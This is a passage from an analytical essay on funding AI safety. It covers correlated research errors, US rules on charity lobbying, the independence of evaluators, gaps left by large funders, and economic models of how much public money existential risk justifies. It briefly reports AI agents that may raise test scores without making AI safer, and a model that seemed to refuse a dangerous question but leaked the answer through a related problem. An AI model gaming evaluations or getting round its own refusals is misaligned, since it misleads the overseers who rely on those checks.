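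Shared mistakes limit what a larger budget can buy. Suppose the error in one study has a variance of 1, and the errors in any two studies have a correlation of ρ. The average of n studies then has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

If each study's error has a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, averaging ten studies reduces the variance to 0.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten studies reduces it only to 0.55, and averaging a million would leave it just above 0.5. A funder could pay for a million studies and still be badly wrong about whether an AI system is safe.

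Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he argues that agents could start with experimental work, which is easier to judge, and use it to improve the methods for checking everything else. That would give funders a reason to spend heavily on measurable problems now, even if agents cannot yet be trusted with the rest. The Apollo proposal takes a similar view of the risk that agents will raise test scores without making AI safer. If that keeps happening, its author would treat this as useful evidence and stop the programme concerned.

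Automation may also change which people are scarce. MATS found that senior engineers get more from AI tools than juniors do, because they notice when the output is poor. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with good research judgement. Many of the 2,000 or more fellows training in 2026 may therefore be preparing for jobs that AI agents will soon do more cheaply, while people who can check the agents' work remain hard to find.

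A commenter on the Apollo proposal asked what an independent group could offer that a team inside Anthropic or OpenAI could not. The companies have the most capable models, plenty of computing power and the money to run agents themselves. If they would pay for the same research anyway, a philanthropic grant for it adds little. The case for outside money is stronger where a company has little reason to do the work, such as testing whether its own safety claims are true.

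## Work that large funders cannot or will not pay for

Some work is hard to fund even when the field as a whole has money to spare. One example is outside testing of an AI company's safety claims when the donor's fortune consists of that company's shares. Tax law, a donor's concern for its reputation, or the cost of reviewing small grants can make other work hard to fund.

### What the law lets charities do

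Most American charities are 501(c)(3) organisations, and donors can deduct gifts to them from taxable income. The law forbids these charities to support or oppose any candidate for office, and limits how much they can lobby, or try to influence legislation.

By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's work. The Conversation's *Charities are allowed to do some lobbying, but many do none* explains that there is no official definition of how much that is. The IRS, the US tax authority, looks at the money spent and the hours staff and volunteers put in. A charity that lobbies too much in any one year may lose its tax exemption.

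Charities that want more certainty can choose a fixed spending limit instead. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* allows a fifth of spending for the smallest charities and never more than $1 million. Super Lawyers' *Can a Nonprofit Increase Its Lobbying?* gives the bands in between, which produce these limits:

| Charity's yearly spending | Lobbying limit | Share of spending |
|---:|---:|---:|
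| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $1 million | $175,000 | 17.5% |
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% |
| $40 million | $1 million | 2.5% |

The lobbying limits date from 1976 and do not rise with inflation, so some larger charities prefer the vague rule, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Prices have risen more than fivefold since then. Private foundations face a stricter rule. They must pay a special tax on any money they spend on lobbying, according to the federal regulation published by FindLaw.

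A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit and take some part in elections, as long as its main purpose is social welfare. A reader of Transformer, a publication about AI and politics, pointed out that donors cannot deduct gifts to such groups or to campaigns from their taxable income.

A 2026 forum post, *Stop donating to AI safety research*, calculates the value of the tax deduction for charitable gifts. A donor who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a charity can deduct all but the first $25,000, which is 0.5 per cent of income. At a rate of 35 per cent, this saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. A gift of $658,750 to a lobbying group would cost the donor the same amount because it isn't deductible, so the group would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match the charity.

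For smaller donors, the difference can disappear. Someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no deduction either way, because the gift does not exceed 0.5 per cent of income. The difference can be much larger for people who give through donor-advised funds or employers' matching schemes, most of which do not support 501(c)(4) groups. If Anthropic's three-to-one match for early employees also excluded these groups, the same gift of shares would have brought a charity four times as much as a lobbying group.

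The post contrasts the more than $100 million that the AI industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with $310,000 from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the biggest spender it found among 501(c)(4) groups working on AI safety. The comparison overstates the gap, because companies also lobby about many things other than safety rules. It is also out of date, because Anthropic has since given $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for limits on AI. That group has passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

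Direct gifts to candidates are scarce for another reason. One person can give a candidate only about $7,000 in an election cycle, so raising $700,000 takes about a hundred donors, however rich they are. Donors must also be citizens or permanent residents, which rules out many of the field's supporters.

Tax law is only part of the explanation. A commenter on the post pointed out that Palisade and PauseAI US, which are 501(c)(3) charities that do advocacy, are also short of money. Foundations could legally support them, so funders' own doubts about advocacy probably matter too. Coefficient Giving does pay for policy research. The post counted only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient made for AI in 2025, but another commenter named five more, each above $1 million. The only grant to a 501(c)(4) that the post identified was $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation,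 in 2024.

Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund will not fill this gap. Olson reported that the company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic chose this restriction itself, since the fund will be a limited liability company and the limits on charities will not apply to it. Anthropic's staff can still give to political causes themselves.

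### Evaluators and the companies they test

METR reviews AI companies' claims about safety, and readers would trust its findings less if the companies paid for them. METR's *Why donate?* says the organization cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. METR also says it has never accepted funding from AI companies.

METR was once less strict. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The present rule excludes gifts from many of the people who are about to become rich and who care most about METR's work. Barnes also wrote that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree, because METR competes for researchers with AI companies, where pay is rising fast.

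One advocate for small donors has written that METR cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation. METR's donation page and its description of its funding do not mention the foundation, but the claim is a reasonable reading of METR's rules. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has essentially the same board as the company. Critics quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy consider this hard to reconcile with a charitable mission. The foundation also plans to support independent testing of AI models through a programme led by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI.

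METR still depends on the companies for access to their models and uses large amounts of free computing from them. It also accepts money from pooled funds such as Longview's, whose managers choose which groups to support, and its rule does not make clear whether that money can include donations from AI company employees.

SecureBio, by contrast, accepted $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, on terms that forbid spending any of it on AI work. The grant went to its division that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. Another division tests AI models, including OpenAI's, and it published a critical evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 while the grant was still pending. That division had found that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave away the answer by solving a closely related problem.

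That is encouraging, but it is one case, and the account comes from the head of the division that received the money. He was less worried about open pressure than about evaluators gradually becoming more generous in their judgments, which one critical report can't rule out. He also pointed out that OpenAI had paid SecureBio's costs for the evaluation itself, and that companies can deny access to evaluators they dislike. A donor with no ties to the industry could pay those costs instead, but couldn't stop companies from denying access.

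Refusing money tied to AI companies can slow a group's work and make it harder to fund. The division's head estimated that refusing money linked to OpenAI would have delayed its work by about six months. He thought it would have been extremely hard to raise enough if the division had also refused money from Anthropic's employees and from Coefficient, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic.

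Other groups accept some industry money. Epoch AI's *Our funding* explains that the research group gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with organisations that work on AI. Policy institutes take industry grants too. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reported that OpenAI would divide $1 million among 14 projects, and that the recipients included the American Enterprise Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The average grant, about $71,000, is too small to make a large institute dependent on OpenAI, but a small one might hesitate to criticise a company that could fund it again.

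### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, announced that it would stop funding a handful of subjects, which made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It also stopped expanding into new causes by default. The foundation said that working on so many subjects had "stretched us too thin" and that the decision did not reflect the value of the work. It also said that it was probably leaving significant opportunities for other donors, and that the staff who recommended its grants had not made the decision.

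Good Ventures did not include a list, but people in the affected fields named research on wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds (AI systems whose interests might matter morally). According to Benjamin Todd, Good Ventures had also stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks and groups associated with the rationalist community, such as MIRI and the website LessWrong. He also listed many think tanks outside the United States that feared seeming influenced by an American donor.

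Dustin Moskovitz wrote in public comments that his energy, attention and political influence were more limited than his money. He worried that work on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious machines, as in the *Terminator* films, but he hoped other donors would support it. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong and lost its funding, emphasises reputation more. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claims that projects had to be obviously free of reputational risk, because Coefficient's staff had too little contact with the donors to argue for exceptions. The hosts warn that the episode is one-sided.

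Other donors filled part of the gap. Coefficient had provided about half the budget of Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity. The Navigation Fund, which spends Jed McCaleb's cryptocurrency fortune, planned to replace that money until at least the end of 2026. It made a similar commitment to insect research at Rethink Priorities, but that group's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still lacked secure funding. Longview now runs a fund for work on digital minds. Reviewers for the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported MIRI.

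By October 2025 Good Ventures was willing to consider funding work on digital minds again, as well as more right-of-centre work on AI policy. A large organisation might survive a funding gap of more than a year, but a researcher who lost a salary in 2024 would probably have had to find another job.

Coefficient estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Coefficient has a reason to be optimistic because it wants more donors, but a difference that large can easily arise when a funder excludes a project. For example, a funder might have a bar of 2 points of good per dollar and exclude a project that starts at 6 points per dollar and falls by 1 point with each $1 million it receives. An outside donor's first $1 million would do 5.5 million points of good there, compared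 with 2 million at the funder's bar. The advantage shrinks as others give and disappears once the project has $4 million.

### Small grants and unusual ideas

A large funder may also turn away an applicant who asks for too little. The Long-Term Future Fund argued in late 2024 that individuals and early projects needed a separate funder, because most large funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Others accepted applications only at certain times, or wanted a longer track record than a newcomer could have. The fund reported that more than two thirds of the researchers in each MATS group usually applied to it, many with competitive proposals.

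The fund calculated that $1 million would pay for about ten people for a year. If half went to people entering the field and half to established researchers outside the AI companies, the money might support five to ten newcomers and two to five researchers. The fund considered this close to the minimum for a useful programme, and thought it would need well over $1 million a year. Its staff were asking for donations, but their arithmetic is simple and uses an ordinary salary. By that standard, the fund's replacement is starting near the minimum, with about $1 million, and the field has grown a lot since the estimate was made.

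The fund acknowledged that other programmes do some of this work, with MATS and BlueDot Impact training newcomers who might once have needed a personal grant. It was more confident about its role in unfamiliar subjects, where it thought other funders took 6 to 24 months to get started. One of its managers, for instance, was trying to build a field of information security aimed at catastrophic risks. Small public platforms are also quick, but the fund noted that a proposal on Manifund may never reach anyone with money and that applicants there cannot keep sensitive details private.

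### The case for small donors

In 2026 several writers urged individual donors to give where large funders could not. Individuals can fund a lobbying group or a critic of the AI companies, and can decide within days. The writers expected money from the new AI fortunes to arrive slowly, perhaps too late for decisions that politicians would soon make. They also argued that new organisations need years to earn officials' trust, and that large donors will at first choose among groups that already exist. A gift of $50,000 that keeps a new group alive in 2026 could therefore determine whether it still exists to receive $5 million in 2028.

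Some groups are looking for such gifts. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* includes the Secure AI Project, which welcomes any amount because more donors would show broader support. PauseAI US and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were also seeking money. But ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers on extinction risk, accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more, so small donors cannot fund all of this work.

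Donors who pool their gifts may lose some freedom over what they fund. Longview's public fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690. Its managers look for projects whose benefits are easy to explain to many kinds of donor, which makes controversial work harder to support. Longview's private funds, for people who give more than $100,000, can take greater risks.

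There is little direct evidence that the neglected work does more good. *Stop donating to AI safety research* gives the example of the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to certain countries. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of a defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it. Lobbying may have decided the outcome, but a small safety group can't expect to have as much influence as one of the world's most valuable companies. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, has estimated that gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. Outsiders can't check most of his reasoning because it is private.

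The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, closed after it failed to raise enough money. One of its defenders blamed funders for setting too high a standard for advocacy, but acknowledged that the group had made hiring mistakes. Its closure could mean that funders neglected a useful organisation or that they judged it correctly.

### Gaps that may be empty for good reason

Tax law and minimum grant sizes keep funders away from good and bad projects alike. But a funder that refuses to support a political campaign out of concern for its reputation may have noticed a danger that a new donor has missed.

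Secrecy is one such danger. Transformer criticised Public First Action for hiding its donors' names while demanding more transparency from AI companies. Opponents can also attack donors whose names are public. Olson described how Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, attacked Anthropic's approach to charity by citing a 2010 blog post by Dario Amodei, now the company's chief executive. In the post, Amodei compared how bad an adult's death is with how bad an infant's is. A group that accepts money from Anthropic's founders may have to answer for their past remarks.

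Political donations can hurt the candidates they are meant to help. Sam Bankman-Fried supported Carrick Flynn, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in 2022. *Stop donating to AI safety research* says this support almost certainly reduced Flynn's chances, though a single defeat cannot show that.

More donors can share the work of defending a controversial grant, but they do not protect the rest of the field if the grant goes wrong. If a clumsy campaign turns one political party against AI safety, officials may stop listening to groups that had no part in it. Suppose a $50,000 gift has a 1 per cent chance of destroying $10 million worth of other groups' work. The expected damage is $100,000, twice the size of the gift. A donor who considers only the campaign's own prospects will overlook this damage, and the most optimistic donor is the most likely to fund the campaign.

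Nobody knows how often this happens. One commenter on Good Ventures' decision searched for hostile articles and found that most concerned FTX or AI risk, not the subjects the foundation had stopped funding. The search was quick, and journalists had less reason to write about subjects that received so little money. Still, it suggests that dropping unusual causes did little to protect Good Ventures from criticism, because AI risk, its largest programme on existential risk, was already criticised more often.

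## How large a public effort the risks might justify

When American agencies consider a rule on car safety or air pollution, they value each death prevented at about $10 million. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life and estimate it from what people pay, or give up in wages, to slightly reduce their own risk of dying. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death values their life at $10 million in this sense.

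In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this method to the risk of human extinction from AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. Jones compares this to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent. He does not claim that 4 per cent was the right amount.

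### A choice between consumption and safety

In Jones's model, a person with income y spends x on lowering the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of several years, humanity dies out with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V,

where u(c) is the wellbeing from consumption now, V is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β is a discount for the future. V covers only the person's own life, so the basic model gives no weight to future generations.

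The best x is the point where one more dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as the consumption it replaces. If s is the share of income spent on safety, Jones shows that this happens when

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the elasticity of risk to spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The remaining risk is δ, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their consumption.

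Jones makes a rough estimate using numbers he considers low. American consumption was about $56,000 per person in 2023, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. He sets the risk at 1 per cent and the elasticity at 0.01, so 1 per cent more spending would lower the risk by a ten-thousandth of its size. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

The full model replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve. After society has spent the equivalent of X years of GDP, the remaining risk is

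δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X],

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that one full year of GDP would remove. Jones's main assumptions are:

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extinction risk without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share that spending could remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
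| Part of that share removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline, spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. Jones finds it best to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would bring the risk down to 0.67 per cent. The best share is 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, and 23.2 per cent if it is 2 per cent. Giving weight to one future generation as large as today's population raises the best share in the baseline to 29.5 per cent.

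Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small, money did little to reduce it, or both. The baseline amount also falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 per cent, or if spending a year's GDP removes only a tenth of the removable risk.

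### Counting all ten years of cost

These percentages are too high given the model's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 per cent of $56,000 each year for ten years would cost each person about $88,000. The risk would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so an agency applying its usual test would reject the programme.

The mismatch appears to come from the length of the period. Jones's equation counts the reduction in risk from ten years of spending, but only one year of the consumption given up to pay for it. Counting all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect on the result as dividing the risk by ten. Since a risk of 0.1 per cent justifies no spending in Jones's equation, his baseline risk of 1 per cent also justifies none after the correction.

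The rough case needs the same correction, because its 1.8 per cent is a share of a single year's income. Spread over ten years, that comes to 0.18 per cent a year. The annual figure stays above zero because a fixed elasticity implies that the first dollars spent are extremely effective.

A large programme can still pass the test if the risk is higher than 1 per cent, as many researchers think it is. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If the risk is 5 per cent and all ten years of cost are included, the optimal spending is 8.3 per cent of GDP a year. A risk of about 2.6 per cent would justify spending 1 per cent of GDP.

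The survey is a weak basis for choosing between these figures. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* quotes a former president of a leading AI association who objected that many of the survey's questions assumed the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction.

### How far spending lowers the risk

The risk estimates at least come from a survey, but Jones had no data for ξ, the effect of spending. The next table keeps his other baseline assumptions and shows how the best share of GDP to spend each year changes with ξ, first in his equation and then with all ten years of cost included.

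| Removable risk that a year's GDP removes (ξ) | Jones's equation, 1% risk | All costs counted, 1% risk | All costs counted, 5% risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 13.6% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0% | 8.8% |
| 90% | 10.5% | 1.4% | 7.8% |

In Jones's equation, the best level of spending is zero until ξ reaches about 15 per cent, then climbs steeply. With all costs counted and a 5 per cent risk, that threshold rises to about 28 per cent. Two people who agree on everything except whether ξ is 25 or 50 per cent could therefore disagree about whether to spend nothing or more than $2 trillion a year. When money is very effective, the best share to spend falls again, because a smaller sum removes most of the risk that money can remove.

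Experiments can't settle how large the public effort should be, because nobody can run the same century twice with different safety budgets. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the danger. In his model, a company building increasingly capable AI needs at least 17 months of research, using all its computing power, to bring the danger below a set limit. If research is only 57 per cent as productive, the company needs 30 months. Gan took the productivity figure from a forecasting group's judgements, so his results show how the time needed depends on research productivity but don't measure that productivity.

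A more concrete measure is the cost of lowering extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points. At $10 million a life, such a reduction is worth about $340 billion to the 340 million people in the United States. In Jones's baseline, even the most effective spending costs roughly $900 billion per reduction of that size, which is why the corrected answer is zero.

Some people who work on these risks think reducing them costs far less. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, estimated that the AI safety community had spent between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion for each 0.01-point reduction in risk. Jones's figure is about 700 times the top of that range.

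NunoSempere guessed that the community had lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, then divided its costs by that reduction. He also warned that the community may have made things worse by drawing attention to AI and helping create some of the leading companies. His estimate is an average over the money spent so far, and the next dollar could reduce risk by much less.

### A case that leaves out future generations

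In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley start from a list of specific measures and estimate their cost. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk at 17 per cent over a century, or about 1.85 per cent in a decade if the risk stays constant. That gives the average American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

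Their measures would cost the United States about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume that the whole package would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they value that reduction in four steps:

- Each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in the catastrophe, so their risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points.
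- Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 lives saved on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About $517 billion of the benefits would go to Americans alive today, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if people born later are not counted. Under less cautious assumptions, including a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

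The case again depends on how much the spending would lower the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about our own, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This makes the figure easier to picture, but it is still a judgement. The package would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, whereas in Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points.

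The argument is much stronger for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost. This calculation doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster.

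Pandemic measures also account for about 94 per cent of the itemised cost. The biggest item is a repeat of President Biden's request for $88.2 billion over five years, for vaccines, protective equipment and similar measures. Another $122 billion would pay for a national network to search wastewater and waterways for new pathogens. Because Shulman and Thornley assess the package as a whole, it could pass the test even if one expensive part did not.

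Shulman and Thornley allow no more than $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. They estimated that spending on catastrophic risks from AI was then under $100 million a year. Philanthropists alone may spend $1.8 billion on AI safety in 2026, which is more than the package's average of $1 billion a year. Their argument supports large public spending on biological risk, but it does not show that AI safety needs hundreds of billions of dollars.

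Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving out future generations. Many longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, think it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government acting on this belief would demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office.

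They also expect the extra spending to achieve little, because each measure against a danger reduces the risk by less when other measures are already in place. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10 per cent chance that an escape causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, lowering the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If an early-warning network had already halved the second chance, safer laboratories would lower the total by only 0.25 points.

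Longtermists can reasonably reject the claim that their view leads to extreme policies, because someone can care equally about people in every century and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of its citizens. But that belief, unlike a cost-benefit test, doesn't give an official a figure for how much to pay for a given reduction in risk.

A donor also faces a stricter test than a government. One commenter on a forum post about Jones's work pointed out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. At that price, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, which would save 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average, is worth about $4 billion. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $40 billion for the same reduction. A donor who gives no weight to future generations would therefore save more lives by giving to global health, even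 though a government could have good reason to fund the package.

### What governments pay for now

One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones. That is about 170 times what philanthropists may spend on AI safety in 2026. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending a third of 1 per cent, or $100 billion, straightforward to justify. That is about 55 times the philanthropic total. The corrected rough case, 0.18 per cent of GDP, comes to about $56 billion, or 31 times the philanthropic total.

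Older comparisons give a much larger ratio. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) wrote that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much on AI safety as the world did in 2024. The post's figure for 2024 spending was just over $100 million. The ratio has shrunk mainly because donors have greatly increased their budgets.

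The table compares the philanthropic total with several public programmes. Some of the figures are averages over several years.

| Programme | Billions of dollars a year | Multiple of AI safety philanthropy in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% of US GDP | 310 | 170 |
| US climate mitigation | 190–370 | 100–200 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package | 40 | 22 |
| Apollo programme, in 2020 prices | 18 | 10 |
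| Biden's pandemic request | 18 | 10 |
| AI safety philanthropy, 2026 | 1.8 | 1 |
| US asteroid defence, 2025 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Lashkari puts American spending on climate mitigation at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP, so a country can spend on this scale to prevent future harm. But the United States did so after decades of argument, and much of the money pays for things that are useful anyway, such as power stations. The Apollo programme cost about $26 billion between 1960 and 1973, or roughly $260 billion in 2020 prices. Even at the height of the Moon race, NASA's entire budget was only about 0.7 per cent of GDP.

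Asteroid defence is a closer comparison, because an asteroid could also kill everyone. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) estimated that the United States spent less than $2 billion on asteroid defence from 2015 to 2024, and about $300 million in 2025. The spending included a 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's path.

Chevalier used these figures to estimate how much the government was valuing each life. She guessed that the programme had halved a yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million that an asteroid would devastate the United States. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 of 340 million Americans on average. Even if the programme cost $3 billion, a generous estimate, the government paid only about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would allow. Taken at face value, the government could have paid up to ten times as much for the same protection and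 still passed its own test.

Public budgets for AI safety are smaller still. Britain's science department, DSIT, planned to give the AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2030. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, along with £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to defend against biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute spends the extra money evenly over four years, its budget will be about £90 million ($120 million) a year, roughly 0.003 per cent of British GDP. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 to set up a similar institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

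### What counts as spending

Jones's model covers everything anyone gives up to lower the risk, including the profits a company loses by delaying a product, so the difference between $310 billion and $1.8 billion is not a funding gap for AI safety organisations. In his comparison with Covid-19, the 4 per cent of GDP was mostly lost economic activity, not government spending. Lashkari notes that most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast companies develop it, so slower development could be one of the largest costs.

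A public effort could therefore rely more on rules than on grants. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that uses 50 per cent of its computing power to build stronger AI, 45 per cent to serve customers and 5 per cent for safety research. A regulator could order the company to move computing power from customers to safety. In one scenario, the chance that humans lose control of AI is assumed to be 75 per cent without such a rule. The rule lowers that chance to 51 per cent, and customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the period of rapid progress.

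Such a rule could cost the government little, though customers would bear a real cost. Those percentages come from the same kind of guesses as Gan's other results, so they are no better as evidence of how large the benefit would be. They do show that a large effort could take place almost entirely inside the companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic will together give Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is up to twice the government's contribution.

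Today's AI safety groups could not use $310 billion a year, since they already struggle to find enough senior researchers. A government that wanted to spend that much would need to build new institutions, train people for years and pay for far more computing. The justified total is an estimate of how much the finished effort might be worth, so it is little help in deciding whether a particular group should get another $1 million this year.

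Jones also leaves open who would pay for a benefit that every country shares. Chevalier notes that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defence, and that other countries spend almost nothing.

Cooperation between countries would make more measures worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so the country would not fund it alone, but a group of countries could gain by sharing the cost.

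### Whether donors can prompt public spending

Governments may spend too little even when they accept that a danger is real. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that a threat of extinction makes people more impatient and therefore less willing to invest in preventing it. For example, if a catastrophe that nobody can prevent has a 50 per cent chance of ending civilisation next year, preventing a different catastrophe this year is worth only about half as much as it would be otherwise. Jones, by contrast, assumes that money can remove part of the danger, and so finds that a greater danger justifies more spending. Both results can hold if only some of the risk can be prevented.

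Politicians also have little to gain from preventing a disaster that voters do not expect. Shulman and Thornley think altruists can help by making the danger more visible and putting specific measures on the political agenda. Public budgets are so much larger than private ones that even a small chance of success could justify donating to this work.

Suppose a $10 million campaign has a 2 per cent chance of causing a government to spend an extra $2 billion, and each public dollar does a quarter as much good as a dollar in grants. The campaign's expected benefit equals that of $10 million in grants (0.02 × $2 billion × 0.25), so it breaks even. With a 4 per cent chance of success, it would do twice as much good as the grants. But if the government would have spent the same money two years later anyway, the campaign's only benefit would be the earlier start.

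The record on pandemics suggests that the chance of winning public money can be low. Covid-19 had killed more than a million Americans and given the public strong reason to care about the next outbreak. Biden asked for $88.2 billion, but the PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 contained only about $2 billion in new money for prevention. Congress dropped another $2.7 billion when it rewrote a larger spending bill. Asteroid defence shows that money may not come quickly even after Congress passes a law. Congress ordered NASA in 2005 to find most of the large asteroids near Earth, but serious work on deflecting them began only in 2015.

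Events can also lead governments to spend money when campaigns could not. Britain's extra money for its AI institute came after security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had put pressure on governments to act. Donors who had already paid for policy staff and research would have had proposals ready by then, although it is hard to tell how much difference those proposals made.

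Donors can also pay for trials that governments may later expand, such as SecureBio's search for new pathogens in wastewater. The national network in Shulman and Thornley's package would cost $18.4 billion to build and $10.4 billion a year to run. A trial costing less than a thousandth of the construction budget can give officials some evidence of how early such a system detects an outbreak and how often it raises false alarms.

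## What a rejection says about a proposal

A donor who looks for a neglected project, such as a small trial that a government might later expand, will often find that other funders have already turned it down. Those funders may have seen a flaw that the donor has missed, or they may have lacked the money to pay for the project or the time to read the proposal.

### The argument that good projects already have money

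80,000 Hours argues that large funders take the best opportunities first and leave weaker ones for others. Economists reason similarly that when enough skilled investors look for underpriced shares, few are left.

In GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013), co-founder Holden Karnofsky made a cautious version of this argument. He had expected donors to favour projects with moving stories and leave strong but dull ones unfunded, but years of searching partly changed his mind. The best-proven health programmes could often attract large funders. Several major foundations were already interested in research into how science works, which GiveWell had picked out as promising and possibly neglected. Even dangers that sound far-fetched had backers, with tens of millions of dollars going into asteroid detection.

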